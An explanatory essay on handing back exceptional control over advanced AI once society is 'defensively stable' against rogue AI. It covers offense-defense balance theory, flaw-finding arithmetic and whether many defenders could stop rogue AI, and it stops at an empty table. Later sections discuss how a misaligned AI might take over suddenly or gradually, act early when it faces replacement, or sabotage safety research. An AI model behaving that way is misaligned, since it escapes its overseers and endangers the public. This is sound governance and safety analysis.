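# Defensive stability against rogue AI as a measurable condition for handing back control

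## What does handing back control mean, and why make it depend on defenses?

In the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), handover is the return of exceptional control over advanced AI to ordinary governments, companies and courts, either at once or in stages. Several proposals for surviving the arrival of very capable AI begin by taking that control away from these institutions. Some would put all frontier development inside one project, and others would have an international body limit what anyone may build. The controller is whichever project, state or international body holds such powers for a limited purpose. One candidate condition for handover is defensive stability, a state in which rogue AI is unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe even when no controller holds exceptional powers.

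### Why some would centralize control

Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any cognitive work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examined a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development. One motive is security. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another motive is rivalry with China. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralizing is wise.

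In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favors having a coalition of mostly democratic countries develop AGI. Members would ban frontier training outside the project. He argues that even a short monopoly on AGI would let the developer slow down at the most dangerous moment, when AI systems are rapidly improving AI systems. A pause of a few months could be very valuable then, but a company or country with a rival close behind could not risk one. Shared ownership would also make it harder for any one country to use superintelligence to establish a dictatorship.

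An international limit, by contrast, restrains everybody and need not involve building anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafts such a limit. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, monitor the chips, and restrict research that leads toward artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt could last decades. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies in several countries would keep developing AI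 under that plan, slowly and under verification, so an international limit does not have to concentrate development in one place.

### Why the power needs an end

All of these arrangements are meant for an emergency, but the powers they create could outlast it. Scher and colleagues concede that central AI infrastructure, monitored training runs and lists of tracked researchers could serve an authoritarian government, although they think the present course carries the greater risk of authoritarianism. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) goes further, arguing that if AI progress becomes fast, sustained and concentrated enough, the first project to build AGI could gain such a lead that it becomes a de facto world government. It might return power to others, but that "would be the project's choice". Forethought acknowledges that this scenario is speculative. Even in less extreme cases,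 a controller that has grown much stronger than its members is hard to hold to a promise, so the members need to settle the terms of handover while they can still insist on them. Hastings-Woodhouse likewise advises planning for the end-state from the day the project starts, if not long before.

Few people have worked on those terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and finds none with criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had done its job. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to leave early. In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic left the same gap when it called for the world to have the option of pausing frontier development. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn points out that Anthropic says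 a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but specifies none of these. Hahn argues that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral.

### Rogue AI, the acute risk period and defensive stability

Rogue AI here covers two dangers. A misaligned system pursues ends that its operators did not intend. A misused system helps a user who wants to cause mass harm, for instance with a new pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Finke uses "rogue AI" only for the first and lists catastrophic misuse separately. Scher and colleagues also separate them, arguing that humanity could probably survive the disasters that people cause with AI tools, whereas a misaligned superintelligence could permanently disempower it. Both matter for handover because a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. For example, making a model perfectly obedient would not stop a murderer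 from using it to kill.

The acute risk period is the time in which a single badly aligned or misused AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The term comes from an account of strategy that MIRI (2017) published with a fundraising appeal. MIRI reasoned that people who make permanent decisions about the future under severe time pressure will probably make them badly, so humanity should first end the acute danger and then use a "stable period" to work out what it wants. MIRI thought the most likely way to end the danger was for one careful project to build an AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities and use it to develop some risk-mitigating technology. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly treats reducing an acute risk as a possible first stage of a halt, after which governments must change how they govern advanced AI and replace local patches with robust solutions.

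A controller can hold off a danger without ending it. Suppose it prevents catastrophe for ten years by finding and shutting down every dangerous training run. The world may still be as fragile as it was at the start, and catastrophe could arrive a year after the controller leaves. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a condition of this kind. It argues that once society is vulnerable to losing control of AI, it can at best keep the loss suspended through testing, oversight and other layers of defense, and may have to do so indefinitely.

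This is why the definition of defensive stability includes the words "even when no controller holds exceptional powers". Whoever judges whether the condition is met therefore has to assess a situation that does not yet exist. The definition allows for serious attacks, even deadly ones, provided that society can recover from them. It also allows ordinary law to continue after handover, including licensing, liability, criminal investigation and inspections by a regulator that answers to a court. Someone must also turn "unlikely" into a number, or at least a standard of proof, before anyone can apply the definition.

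Defensive stability depends mainly on resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb and recover from harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research goals, includes under this heading preparation for biological, chemical and cyber threats, AI systems that specialize in defense, and institutions that recover better from disruption. A society can improve in all these areas and still fall short of defensive stability if attackers improve faster.

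### A date, an achievement or a state of the world

The simplest trigger for handover is a date. MacAskill's note contains a draft treaty for a project called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite consortium. The treaty is explicitly interim, and its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee decides when a system counts as AGI, so the deadline partly depends on a technical judgment. Members must negotiate at the deadline, but they don't have to agree to a handover. They could make the project permanent, and the United States, which holds 52 percent of the votes in MacAskill's design, could block any major change.

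Nobody can dispute whether a date has come, but a date has no connection to the level of danger. Scher and colleagues, who want a long halt, say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is. A known expiry date can also add to the risk, since, as Finke notes, developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend the last months preparing a surge.

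Scher and colleagues intend the 2025 MIRI agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they tie mainly to a technical achievement. They suggest what might show that this point has been reached but leave the details open. The conditions may include an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving problems and "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods". They also list strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI development project. World leaders might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power.

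The list covers more than alignment. It includes controls on misuse, which concern the world outside the laboratory, and a global project, which would be a new controller. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions. Lifting the halt on those terms would therefore move exceptional power from one body to another, and control would still need to be handed back.

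The consensus on alignment methods is the part that most directly addresses MIRI's central fear, but it has two weaknesses as a trigger for handing back control. First, even if experts agree that a method works, some developers may skip it to save time or money, and the method does not prevent deliberate misuse. Second, the consensus may never form. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment cannot be solved and would not be enough if it were, and proposes that society become more resilient and keep monitoring the effects of AI. If alignment cannot be solved, a controller required to wait until it is would never give up its powers, however well the world had learned to protect itself.

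The remaining kind of trigger is a state of the world, such as defensive stability. None of the published proposals above makes a controller's exit depend on measured defenses. Finke comes closest, suggesting "preparedness" as a possible condition for relaxing a limit on training. Preparedness here includes both alignment research and society's resilience to cyberattacks and economic upheaval. Finke says that how to determine such progress is an open problem.

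The argument for this trigger is that if control is justified because one rogue system could ruin everything, that justification lapses once no single rogue system can. The trigger does not require every AI system to be aligned, just as public health does not require every person to be free of infection. Alignment still helps, since there are fewer rogue systems to withstand when developers reliably build well-behaved ones, but other measures can make up for a shortfall in it, up to a point. Resilience measures also have a practical appeal. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls them highly tractable because, unlike other proposals, they depend neither on slowing AI development, which is politically contentious, nor on solving alignment. That is a reason to start on them, though it does not show that they will be enough.

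Scher and colleagues argue that some AI-enabled technologies, possibly including biological weapons, will probably favor the attacker so heavily that defense is infeasible. Even where defense eventually wins, attackers may have the better tools first. Superintelligence might also produce weapons that nobody has thought to prepare for. These are serious objections to the hope that the world will soon reach defensive stability, but weaker objections to using defensive stability as the test for handing back control. If defense is infeasible, ending control would be dangerous on any date, so it would be correct not to permit it. The drawback is that the condition for ending control might never be met.

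A related dispute concerns who runs the defenses. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, imagined an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that physically shut down equipment on which rogue AI seems to be running. He argued that many states and companies could build it piece by piece, and that this would be safer than one laboratory imposing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied by asking who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. If the defenses work only because some authority is allowed to inspect and disable anyone's machines, that authority is a controller, and the world is not yet defensively stable in the sense required for handing back control.

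### Handing over too early or too late

Whatever the trigger, handover can come too early or too late. If the controller gives up its powers too early, a rogue system could still cause an irreversible catastrophe, at worst human extinction. If the controller keeps its powers after the world could have managed without them, people miss out on the medical and economic benefits of AI that the restrictions prevent, and they spend longer under an authority that may come to like having power.

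Handing back control a year or two late is probably a milder error than handing it back too early. But a late handover can also become irreversible, if the controller uses the extra time to make itself impossible to remove. Delay can also cause the danger it was meant to avert, because members who regard the regime as obsolete have more reason to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement.

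A little arithmetic shows how the two errors set the standard of proof. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence at a given review, that the world is already defensively stable. Let *E* be the expected loss from handing over when it is not, and *L* the loss from waiting until the next review when it is. Handing over then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*E* and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, so handover is the better choice when

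*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

To use invented numbers, if *E* is 99 times *L*, the evidence has to justify more than 99 percent confidence. If *E* is only four times *L*, because there is a real chance that a controller who stays will never leave, confidence above 80 percent is enough. The formula leaves out the harm of waiting in an unstable world while covert projects are possible, and including it lowers the threshold somewhat. The ratio of *E* to *L* is a political judgment, and people who most fear extinction will set it very differently from people who most fear permanent dictatorship.

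The parties involved will also have reasons to distort the evidence. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to satisfy the letter of any exit condition, and warns that other actors may spend resources on keeping restrictions in place after AI development has become safe. A controller that certifies that it is still needed is an obvious example of an actor prolonging restrictions.

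### Why the state must be observable

Defensive stability can serve as a trigger only if people can tell when it has been reached, including governments that do not trust the controller or one another. Finke argues that a good exit condition needs to be both accurate, meaning that it reflects the true level of risk, and verifiable, meaning that it is unambiguous whether the condition has been met. These properties tend to conflict. A date is almost perfectly verifiable but barely accurate. Defensive stability is accurate by definition, but nobody can observe it directly, so any workable version has to rely on observable indicators of it.

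A long run of years without a disaster is the most obvious indicator, but a poor one. Finke argues that an absence of AI incidents while a treaty restricts development is weak evidence that unrestricted development would be safe. Opinion surveys are easy to conduct, but people can be wrong about their own readiness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, includes data from a World Economic Forum survey in which 409 respondents from 57 countries said how prepared they thought they were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Better indicators are things an outsider can count or test while the controller is still in place, such as how long operators take to repair a known software flaw, or the share of synthetic DNA orders that suppliers screen for dangerous sequences.

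## What is an offense-defense balance, and can it be measured?

Scholars of international security define the offense-defense balance as the attacker's cost of reaching a given goal divided by the defender's cost of preventing it. A conflict is defense-dominant when this ratio is above 1. The comparison matters because indicators of defense mean little without some estimate of what attackers can do. For example, a ten-day repair time for a software flaw is reassuring if attackers need a month to exploit it, but alarming if they need only an afternoon.

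The idea has become popular among people who worry about AI and engineered pathogens. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, advocates "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct accepts part of this program but rejects a simple version in which inventors improve defenses until defense wins. Under that version, a controller could hand back its powers once a single number passed 1, but the essay argues that no such number exists. Offense-defense theorists wrote mostly about wars between states, so applying their work to handover requires inference.

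### From armies to a cost ratio

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace the modern concept to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Jervis was writing about the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He argued that attack can be easier than defense either because money spent on attacking achieves more than money spent on defending, or because the side that moves first gains a large advantage. He thought that when offense is easy, states fear one another more and are more willing to attack preventively. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, likewise argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

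Other scholars doubt that the link is so simple. James Fearon suggested in 1997 that when offense dominates on land, the outcome of a war becomes harder to predict, which may deter cautious leaders from starting one. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) models states that choose between arming, fighting and keeping the peace. In this model, states fare worst when offense has an intermediate advantage, so a small shift toward defense could leave everyone worse off.

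In 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They treated first-strike advantage as a separate matter. They held the geography and the goal of taking territory fixed, and assumed that both sides plan and fight competently. Without that assumption, a well-fortified country could count as easy to conquer just because its generals were incompetent.

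Sean Lynn-Jones had offered a similar definition in 1995, under which the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a defender who has invested $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this definition assumes the ratio is the same at every scale, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the problem by tying their ratio to what the defender has actually spent. But under both definitions, an attack either succeeds or fails, which suits the capture of a province better than an attempt to disrupt a country's infrastructure.

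Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a function *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing *A* against a defender who has invested *D*. Success might be an area of land, a number of hours without electricity or the probability of some event. They then choose a level of success, *S*\*, and ask how little the attacker can spend to reach it. Their own ratio rises as attack gets easier. Turned upside down, so that higher values favor defense, it is

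*B*(*D*) = min{*A* : *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*\*} / *D*.

The balance *B* thus depends on both *D* and *S*\*. Someone who accepts a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe can usually spend less than someone who insists on near certainty. Low thresholds matter most for defensive stability, because even a 1 percent chance of an irreversible catastrophe is intolerable if many people can afford it.

Even a correct ratio does not determine who wins, because that also depends on budgets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the balance for sabotaging a power grid is 3:1 and that its operators spend $10 million on security. An attacker then needs $30 million, so a criminal gang with $1 million will fail and a government with $1 billion will succeed, although the conflict is defense-dominant in both cases. Now suppose that stopping a homemade pathogen costs a thousand times as much as making it, a balance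 of 1:1,000. If making the pathogen costs $100,000, stopping it costs $100 million, which rich governments can afford. Defensive stability is therefore possible even when some conflicts are offense-dominant, as long as defenders can afford enough protection against the attackers who are likely to exist, and pay for it.

### Skill, complexity and the cost of Stuxnet

Critics of offense-defense theory have long complained that nobody can sort weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. A tank can lead an invasion or repel one. The problem is worse with software, because a program that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for the defender.

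Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, avoids the problem by looking at skills and organizations instead of weapons. She argues that the balance depends mainly on how well each side manages complex information technology and on how complex each side's goals are, with defense usually being more complicated. A more skilled organization can reach the same objective with fewer resources, so the same technology can produce different balances for different pairs of opponents. International Security's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, a short policy version of Slayton's argument, attributes most failures of cyber defense to poor management.

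Glaser and Kaufmann hold skill fixed, while Slayton lets it vary. Slayton's approach is better for deciding whether to hand back control, because the controller's exit would expose real hospitals and water companies, many of which update their software late or not at all. A balance calculated for competent defenders would overstate how safe these organizations would be.

Slayton tested the theory on Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel used to attack Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities in 2010. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders only tens of millions, a balance of very roughly 10:1 in favor of defense. Many analysts had instead taken Stuxnet as proof that attackers dominate cyberspace. The expensive part was damaging the centrifuges without being noticed, rather than getting into the computers, because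 the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran the centrifuges and much of that knowledge was never written down. The worm set back the nuclear program by less than three months.

Yet the attack went ahead. Both sides valued the nuclear program at roughly $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on the worm or on stopping it, so leaders were probably not thinking about cost. Slayton concludes that a useful balance should compare what each side gains after subtracting its costs. That makes sense for governments with known interests, but it is hard to apply to rogue AI. Nobody knows what a terrorist would pay for a million deaths, or how much a misaligned system would value escaping human control. For such attackers, it is safer to ask what they have the resources to do than what would deter them.

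The Stuxnet estimate is also a poor guide to present costs. Skilled labor accounted for most of the spending on both sides, and AI has since made much of that labor cheaper. Hacking may have become cheap while obtaining the secrets of a particular plant stayed expensive, which would change the ratio by an amount that can't be estimated from a 2010 case. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars lean toward the view that cyberspace favors offense but have reached no consensus.

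### A balance for every goal and every pair of rivals

The essay in The Course Correct uses invented countries to show that even a small world contains many offense-defense balances. Countryland wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace. Attacking takes three times the resources of defending, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland then decides to take the whole country, Nationplace's small population would be spread thin along every front, and the balance falls to 1:1 even though neither side's technology has changed. Improving Nationplace's defenses only against the smaller attack may even encourage Countryland to attempt the larger one.

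The same thing can happen with rogue AI. Banks may be well protected against a thief who attacks one of them, because the others can lend it money and staff while it recovers. The balance would be different for an AI system that attacked all of them at once, because no bank would be left to help. Defensive stability concerns the largest goals, which also have the fewest precedents.

Two rivals also have two balances, because either may attack. In the essay's example, Nationplace has neglected defensive forces and built an excellent army for invasion, while Countryland's plains are exposed. When Nationplace attacks Countryland, the balance is 1:6. Countryland must therefore spend $3 to overcome each dollar of Nationplace's defense, but $6 to withstand each dollar of Nationplace's offense. Attacking is the cheaper option for Countryland even though it is bad at it. Nationplace is good at both,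 but its money goes twice as far in attack. The essay multiplies the two balances to get what it calls the compound balance, an idea it takes from Glaser and Kaufmann:

3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

The result is below 1, so both countries have a reason to prefer attack, even though one of the two balances favors defense quite strongly. The product leaves out many factors, including retaliation and how much either side wants the other's land. The essay concedes that who strikes first depends on context.

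Only one offense-defense balance matters for some dangers, such as a lone terrorist with a pathogen, because society is always the defender. But the essay notes that in a confrontation with a misaligned autonomous system, or between great powers, the people under threat may want to strike first. This could matter a great deal after handover, because a government that suspects a neighbor of losing control of an AI project might bomb the neighbor's data centers. The neighbor, expecting this, might act sooner. Better defenses against rogue AI would reduce the temptation to strike first only if they improved faster than the means of doing so.

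Greater safety in one conflict can also create danger in another. Countryland builds impenetrable walls, which raise the balance against Nationplace's attack from 1:6 to 1:1 and the compound balance from 1:2 to 3:1. A third country, Stateground, has a secret stockpile of contagious biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people, and the walls remove that fear. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 1:50, the geometric mean of the two conflicts is √(3 × 0.02), or about 1:4, so offense has the advantage in the world as a whole. The essay leaves open whether to use a geometric mean, and any average could hide a single fatal weakness.

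The story is contrived, and as the essay notes, the problem may disappear if people still cross the border in large numbers. A vaccine could more plausibly have the same effect. A state that had immunized its own population against a pathogen in its arsenal would have less to fear from using it. Sharing the vaccine with every country would remove that advantage. So a certifier needs to know who has a defense as well as whether it works.

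### When both sides spend more

AI is likely to let both attackers and defenders put more effort into a conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that even equal growth on both sides often shifts the balance between them. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit unknown software flaws, growing investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe explain the pattern with two mechanisms. At low levels of investment, the defender cannot protect everything, and an attacker with more resources gets better at finding the gaps. At high levels, the defender begins to cover the whole surface, and the attacker runs out of gaps to exploit. A wall along half a border is worth much less than half as much as a complete wall, because an invader can go around it. In 1940, Germany bypassed the fortifications of the Maginot Line by invading France through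 Belgium. Cost was one reason the French had not extended the line, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that doubling both sides' resources would have favored the defense more.

An invented example makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose that a program contains 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, and each finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds in time. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, and their expected number is

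100*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.1, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If both sides improve until *p* is 0.5, the attacker has 25, which is the maximum. At 0.99 it has about 1. As *p* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the defender goes from finding 10 flaws to finding 50, so its own records would show a fivefold improvement even though it is in more danger than before. A controller that left at that point because of the defender's progress would be leaving when the attacker had the most usable flaws.

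Even in the last case, with *p* at 0.99, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is about 63 percent, and one may be enough. The chance falls to about 10 percent when *p* reaches 0.999.

The example also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender fixes only half of them, the expected number of usable flaws becomes 100*p*(1 − *p*/2), and the later, defensive phase never occurs.

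| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 50 |

Throughout the last column, better search by both sides helps the attacker. A society that was excellent at finding flaws but slow to repair them would be worse off than one in which nobody could find much. Huntley and Shives argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* that if finding flaws costs both sides the same, neither has an edge in the search itself, but their other costs differ. International Security's policy brief points out that defenders do have some advantages, because they have complete access to their systems and can check software before they release it. If those advantages let the defender find 90 percent of the flaws while the attacker finds 50 percent,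 and the defender fixes every flaw it finds, the number of usable flaws falls from 25 to 5.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) also expects AI to favor offense in the short term and defense in the long term. But Garfinkel and Dafoe think missile defense probably fails to meet the conditions for this pattern, while defense against drone swarms may meet them.

### Does new technology change the balance at all?

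History gives some reason to doubt that technology shifts the offense-defense balance very far. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of humanity killed in war varied enormously from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend, even as weapons advanced from swords to airstrikes. This may be because every attacker must also defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also exposes the people who use it.

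If this is right, anyone who predicts that AI will overturn the balance bears the burden of proof, and the case for having a controller at all is weaker. But deaths per head do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often leaders choose to fight and how many people live within reach of the armies. They can even rise when defense gets stronger, as in the First World War, when machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a great advantage and millions of men died in the stalemate that followed. Cannons had earlier undone the advantage of castles, and tanks later helped attackers to move again. Deaths per head could have stayed flat over six centuries even if the balance swung widely.

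National totals also don't show how much harm one person can do. Rapid-fire guns and explosives have greatly increased the number of people a lone killer can murder in an hour, regardless of how the balance between armies has changed. Misuse of AI could likewise increase the harm one person can do. The need to defend also doesn't restrain every attacker. A suicidal terrorist has no conquests to hold, and an AI system that can copy itself to many computers may lose most of them without much harm to its plans. The historical record is a good reason not to make confident forecasts in either direction. It cannot show that the balance for an irreversible catastrophe is stable, because the data include no such catastrophe.

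Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, take a different approach and ask which features of an AI system push it toward harmful or protective uses. They treat society as a whole as the defender. They think that offensive uses often have a natural advantage, since exploiting a weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything, but that the same system can favor offense in one field and defense in another. Their taxonomy has six elements:

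- the raw capabilities of the system, both their breadth and their depth
- who can use the system, and how they can interact with it
- how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another model
- how its developers release it and how far it spreads
- the safeguards and mitigations around it
- the social and technical setting in which people use it

The taxonomy has no weights or units, so nobody can compute a balance from it, but it helps identify what handover would change. A controller that restricts access to models, or decides who may modify and release them, directly affects several of the six elements. Handover would change all of those at once. Any balance evaluators measured under the controller would therefore be out of date as soon as the controller left, unless they had tested defenders against attackers who had the tools handover would release.

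### What evaluators can measure

Slayton doubts that the balance can be measured precisely. Working out the costs of Stuxnet, one of the most closely studied cyberattacks, took a lot of work and produced only order-of-magnitude estimates years after the event. The political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that breaches are public enough to yield good statistics. In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton replied that companies and governments hide many breaches, and that successful intruders seldom reveal their failed attempts, which also cost them money.

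Valeriano suggested wargames as another source of data. Slayton asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise about this. The organizer said that the exercise did not count intrusion attempts, because recording them would distract the participants, and that it was too artificial to be a good source of data. AI weakens the first objection, because an attacking program can log every attempt and its cost without distraction. The lack of realism is harder to fix, since a test network may not have the neglected machines and tired staff of a real one.

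Evaluators can therefore measure fairly well what a particular attack costs against a particular system, how often it succeeds at a given budget, and how long defenders take to detect and repair the damage. They can also estimate how many flaws both sides have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose that the defender and an independent team of testers each find 50 flaws in a program, and that 25 appear on both lists. Each side found half of the flaws that the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all the flaws. The program therefore probably contains about 100 flaws, including 25 that neither side has found. The estimate will be too low if the two sides search in the same way. If they used the same AI model and 45 of their flaws matched, the calculation would give a total of only 56, even if the program contained many more flaws that the model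 could not find.

Other quantities cannot be measured. Nobody can observe how much a hidden attacker values its goal, or estimate the cost of an attack not yet imagined. Tests at today's level of spending cannot be used to determine whether the next tenfold increase will help the attacker or the defender. Measuring a balance for the whole world would require listing every conflict in it and agreeing on how to weigh them. A certifier could reasonably claim that attackers with a stated budget, tools and goal succeed in fewer than one in a thousand realistic trials against current defenses. To certify defensive stability, the certifier would still have to judge how many such attackers there will be, and whether any of them will have a larger budget or a better idea.

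## Could rogue AI be stopped without a single controller?

Defensive stability is possible only if someone other than a controller can stop rogue AI. People who disagree about whether this can be done often have different systems in mind. Some picture a program that has escaped from a company and still needs ordinary data centers, while others picture a superintelligence with copies everywhere and weapons nobody has thought of. A defense that would stop the escaped program might be useless against the superintelligence.

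After handover, police, regulators, armies and companies would defend against rogue AI, each with limited powers. Stopping it would depend on whether they could together do enough in time.

### The case for many defenders

Buterin set out his program of defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He favors defenses that put nobody in charge, such as cleaner indoor air, early warning of epidemics and software with mathematical proofs of its security. His argument is partly that people can live under small, local authorities where defense is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but tend to accept a strong protector where attack is easy.

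A major advantage of such defenses is that nobody has to identify the attacker. A filter that removes a virus from the air works equally well whether a terrorist or a misaligned AI released it. It would also protect citizens against a controller that attacked them with a virus.

Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralized defense, has since conceded that this may not be enough. In January 2025 he suggested a fallback that could cut the world's available AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two during a critical period. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. This is narrower than most proposals for a controller, but it would still give exceptional power to anyone who could switch off nearly all the world's AI.

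The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relies more on AI itself. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), he argues that AI labor could speed up work on alignment, risk evaluation and ways to restrain dangerous development. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the defenses in place. Better defenses raise the level of capability at which AI could disempower humanity, which leaves more time to improve them further.

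Carlsmith takes several objections seriously. People may be unable to tell whether an AI system's safety work is good. A misaligned system might sabotage that work while doing everything else well. And systems capable enough to help may already be capable enough to go rogue. He was writing about how to get through the arrival of powerful AI, and did not propose a test for handover. But if he is right, a controller that restrained development could use the time to build defenses that would outlast the controller.

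### The case for central control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials. Some of the world's billions of people would have used one, and no city could have protected itself.

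Ordinary law is badly suited to such a technology because it mostly punishes people after they have done harm. Bostrom argued that only a world with extremely effective preventive policing and global governance could survive some black balls. He described the surveillance this might require and acknowledged that a government could abuse it. He presented the hypothesis as a possibility. Nobody has shown that advanced AI would produce a black ball, though the record of earlier technologies cannot rule it out.

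In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes was also pessimistic, but for different reasons. Even if some careful people had already built an AGI that did what they wanted, he doubted they could protect everyone else from a careless developer. He argued that destruction is often easier than protection. Careful people would also hesitate to break laws, act without permission or give their own AI much power, while an out-of-control AGI would have no such scruples.

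MIRI is more pessimistic. It argues that defenders would need AI about as capable as the attacker's, because a superintelligence would find weaknesses that weaker opponents had never considered. But nobody knows how to build a superintelligence that defenders could trust, so in MIRI's view a defensive one would also be rogue. MIRI concludes that only a worldwide halt would work, and somebody would have to enforce it. This view is very hard to test in advance, since MIRI would learn little about superintelligence from a successful defense against any weaker system.

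The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns for an AI safety treaty, argues that an alignment project makes humanity safer only if its AI can stop other people's AI, because some developers may fail to align theirs or may misuse it. The group lists some exceptions. The first AGI might quickly become superintelligent and block its rivals, or its owners might use it for one drastic act that ends the danger. A treaty might prevent unsafe projects, or states might deter one another from pursuing them by threatening sabotage.

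Most of these exceptions still require a controller. An AGI that blocks all its rivals is itself a controller or makes its owner one, and a treaty needs someone to enforce it. Deterrence between states could continue after control is handed back, but it would do little to stop a small group working in secret and nothing to stop a system that had already escaped.

### Sudden and gradual takeovers

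A misaligned AI system could take over gradually or suddenly. In a gradual takeover, companies and governments adopt the system because it works well, and it accumulates money, access and influence before it tries to take control. A sudden takeover could begin inside the laboratory soon after training, with the system exploiting existing weaknesses. The system might be superhuman at hacking and roughly as good as people at long-term planning, without being superintelligent in general.

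Even a sensible rogue AI might act before it is sure to win. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model whose developers will replace it within months may have to act at the first opportunity or never. Early, clumsy attempts are therefore plausible, and decentralized defenders have the best chance of stopping these.

The law puts defenders at a disadvantage. A rogue system can run on any computer it breaks into, and it can use stolen money to pay for help. A defensive AI that obeys its owners must also obey the laws that bind them. It may remove an intruder from a machine if the machine's owner agrees. If the owner refuses, perhaps only the police may act, and their authority ends at their country's border. If a system takes over without breaking any law, nobody has legal grounds to interfere.

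Legislatures could give more power to the police, the army, the intelligence services or licensed security companies. But powers broad enough to match a lawless AI could also threaten citizens, and concentrating them in one body would recreate the single controller. Defenders can lawfully draw on public trust, money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, none of which a rogue system that has to hide can easily use.

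In 2025, researchers tried to rate the balance between offense and defense domain by domain. They called the ratings speculative and did not calculate a cost ratio for any domain.

| Domain | Rating | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defense |
|---|---|---|---|
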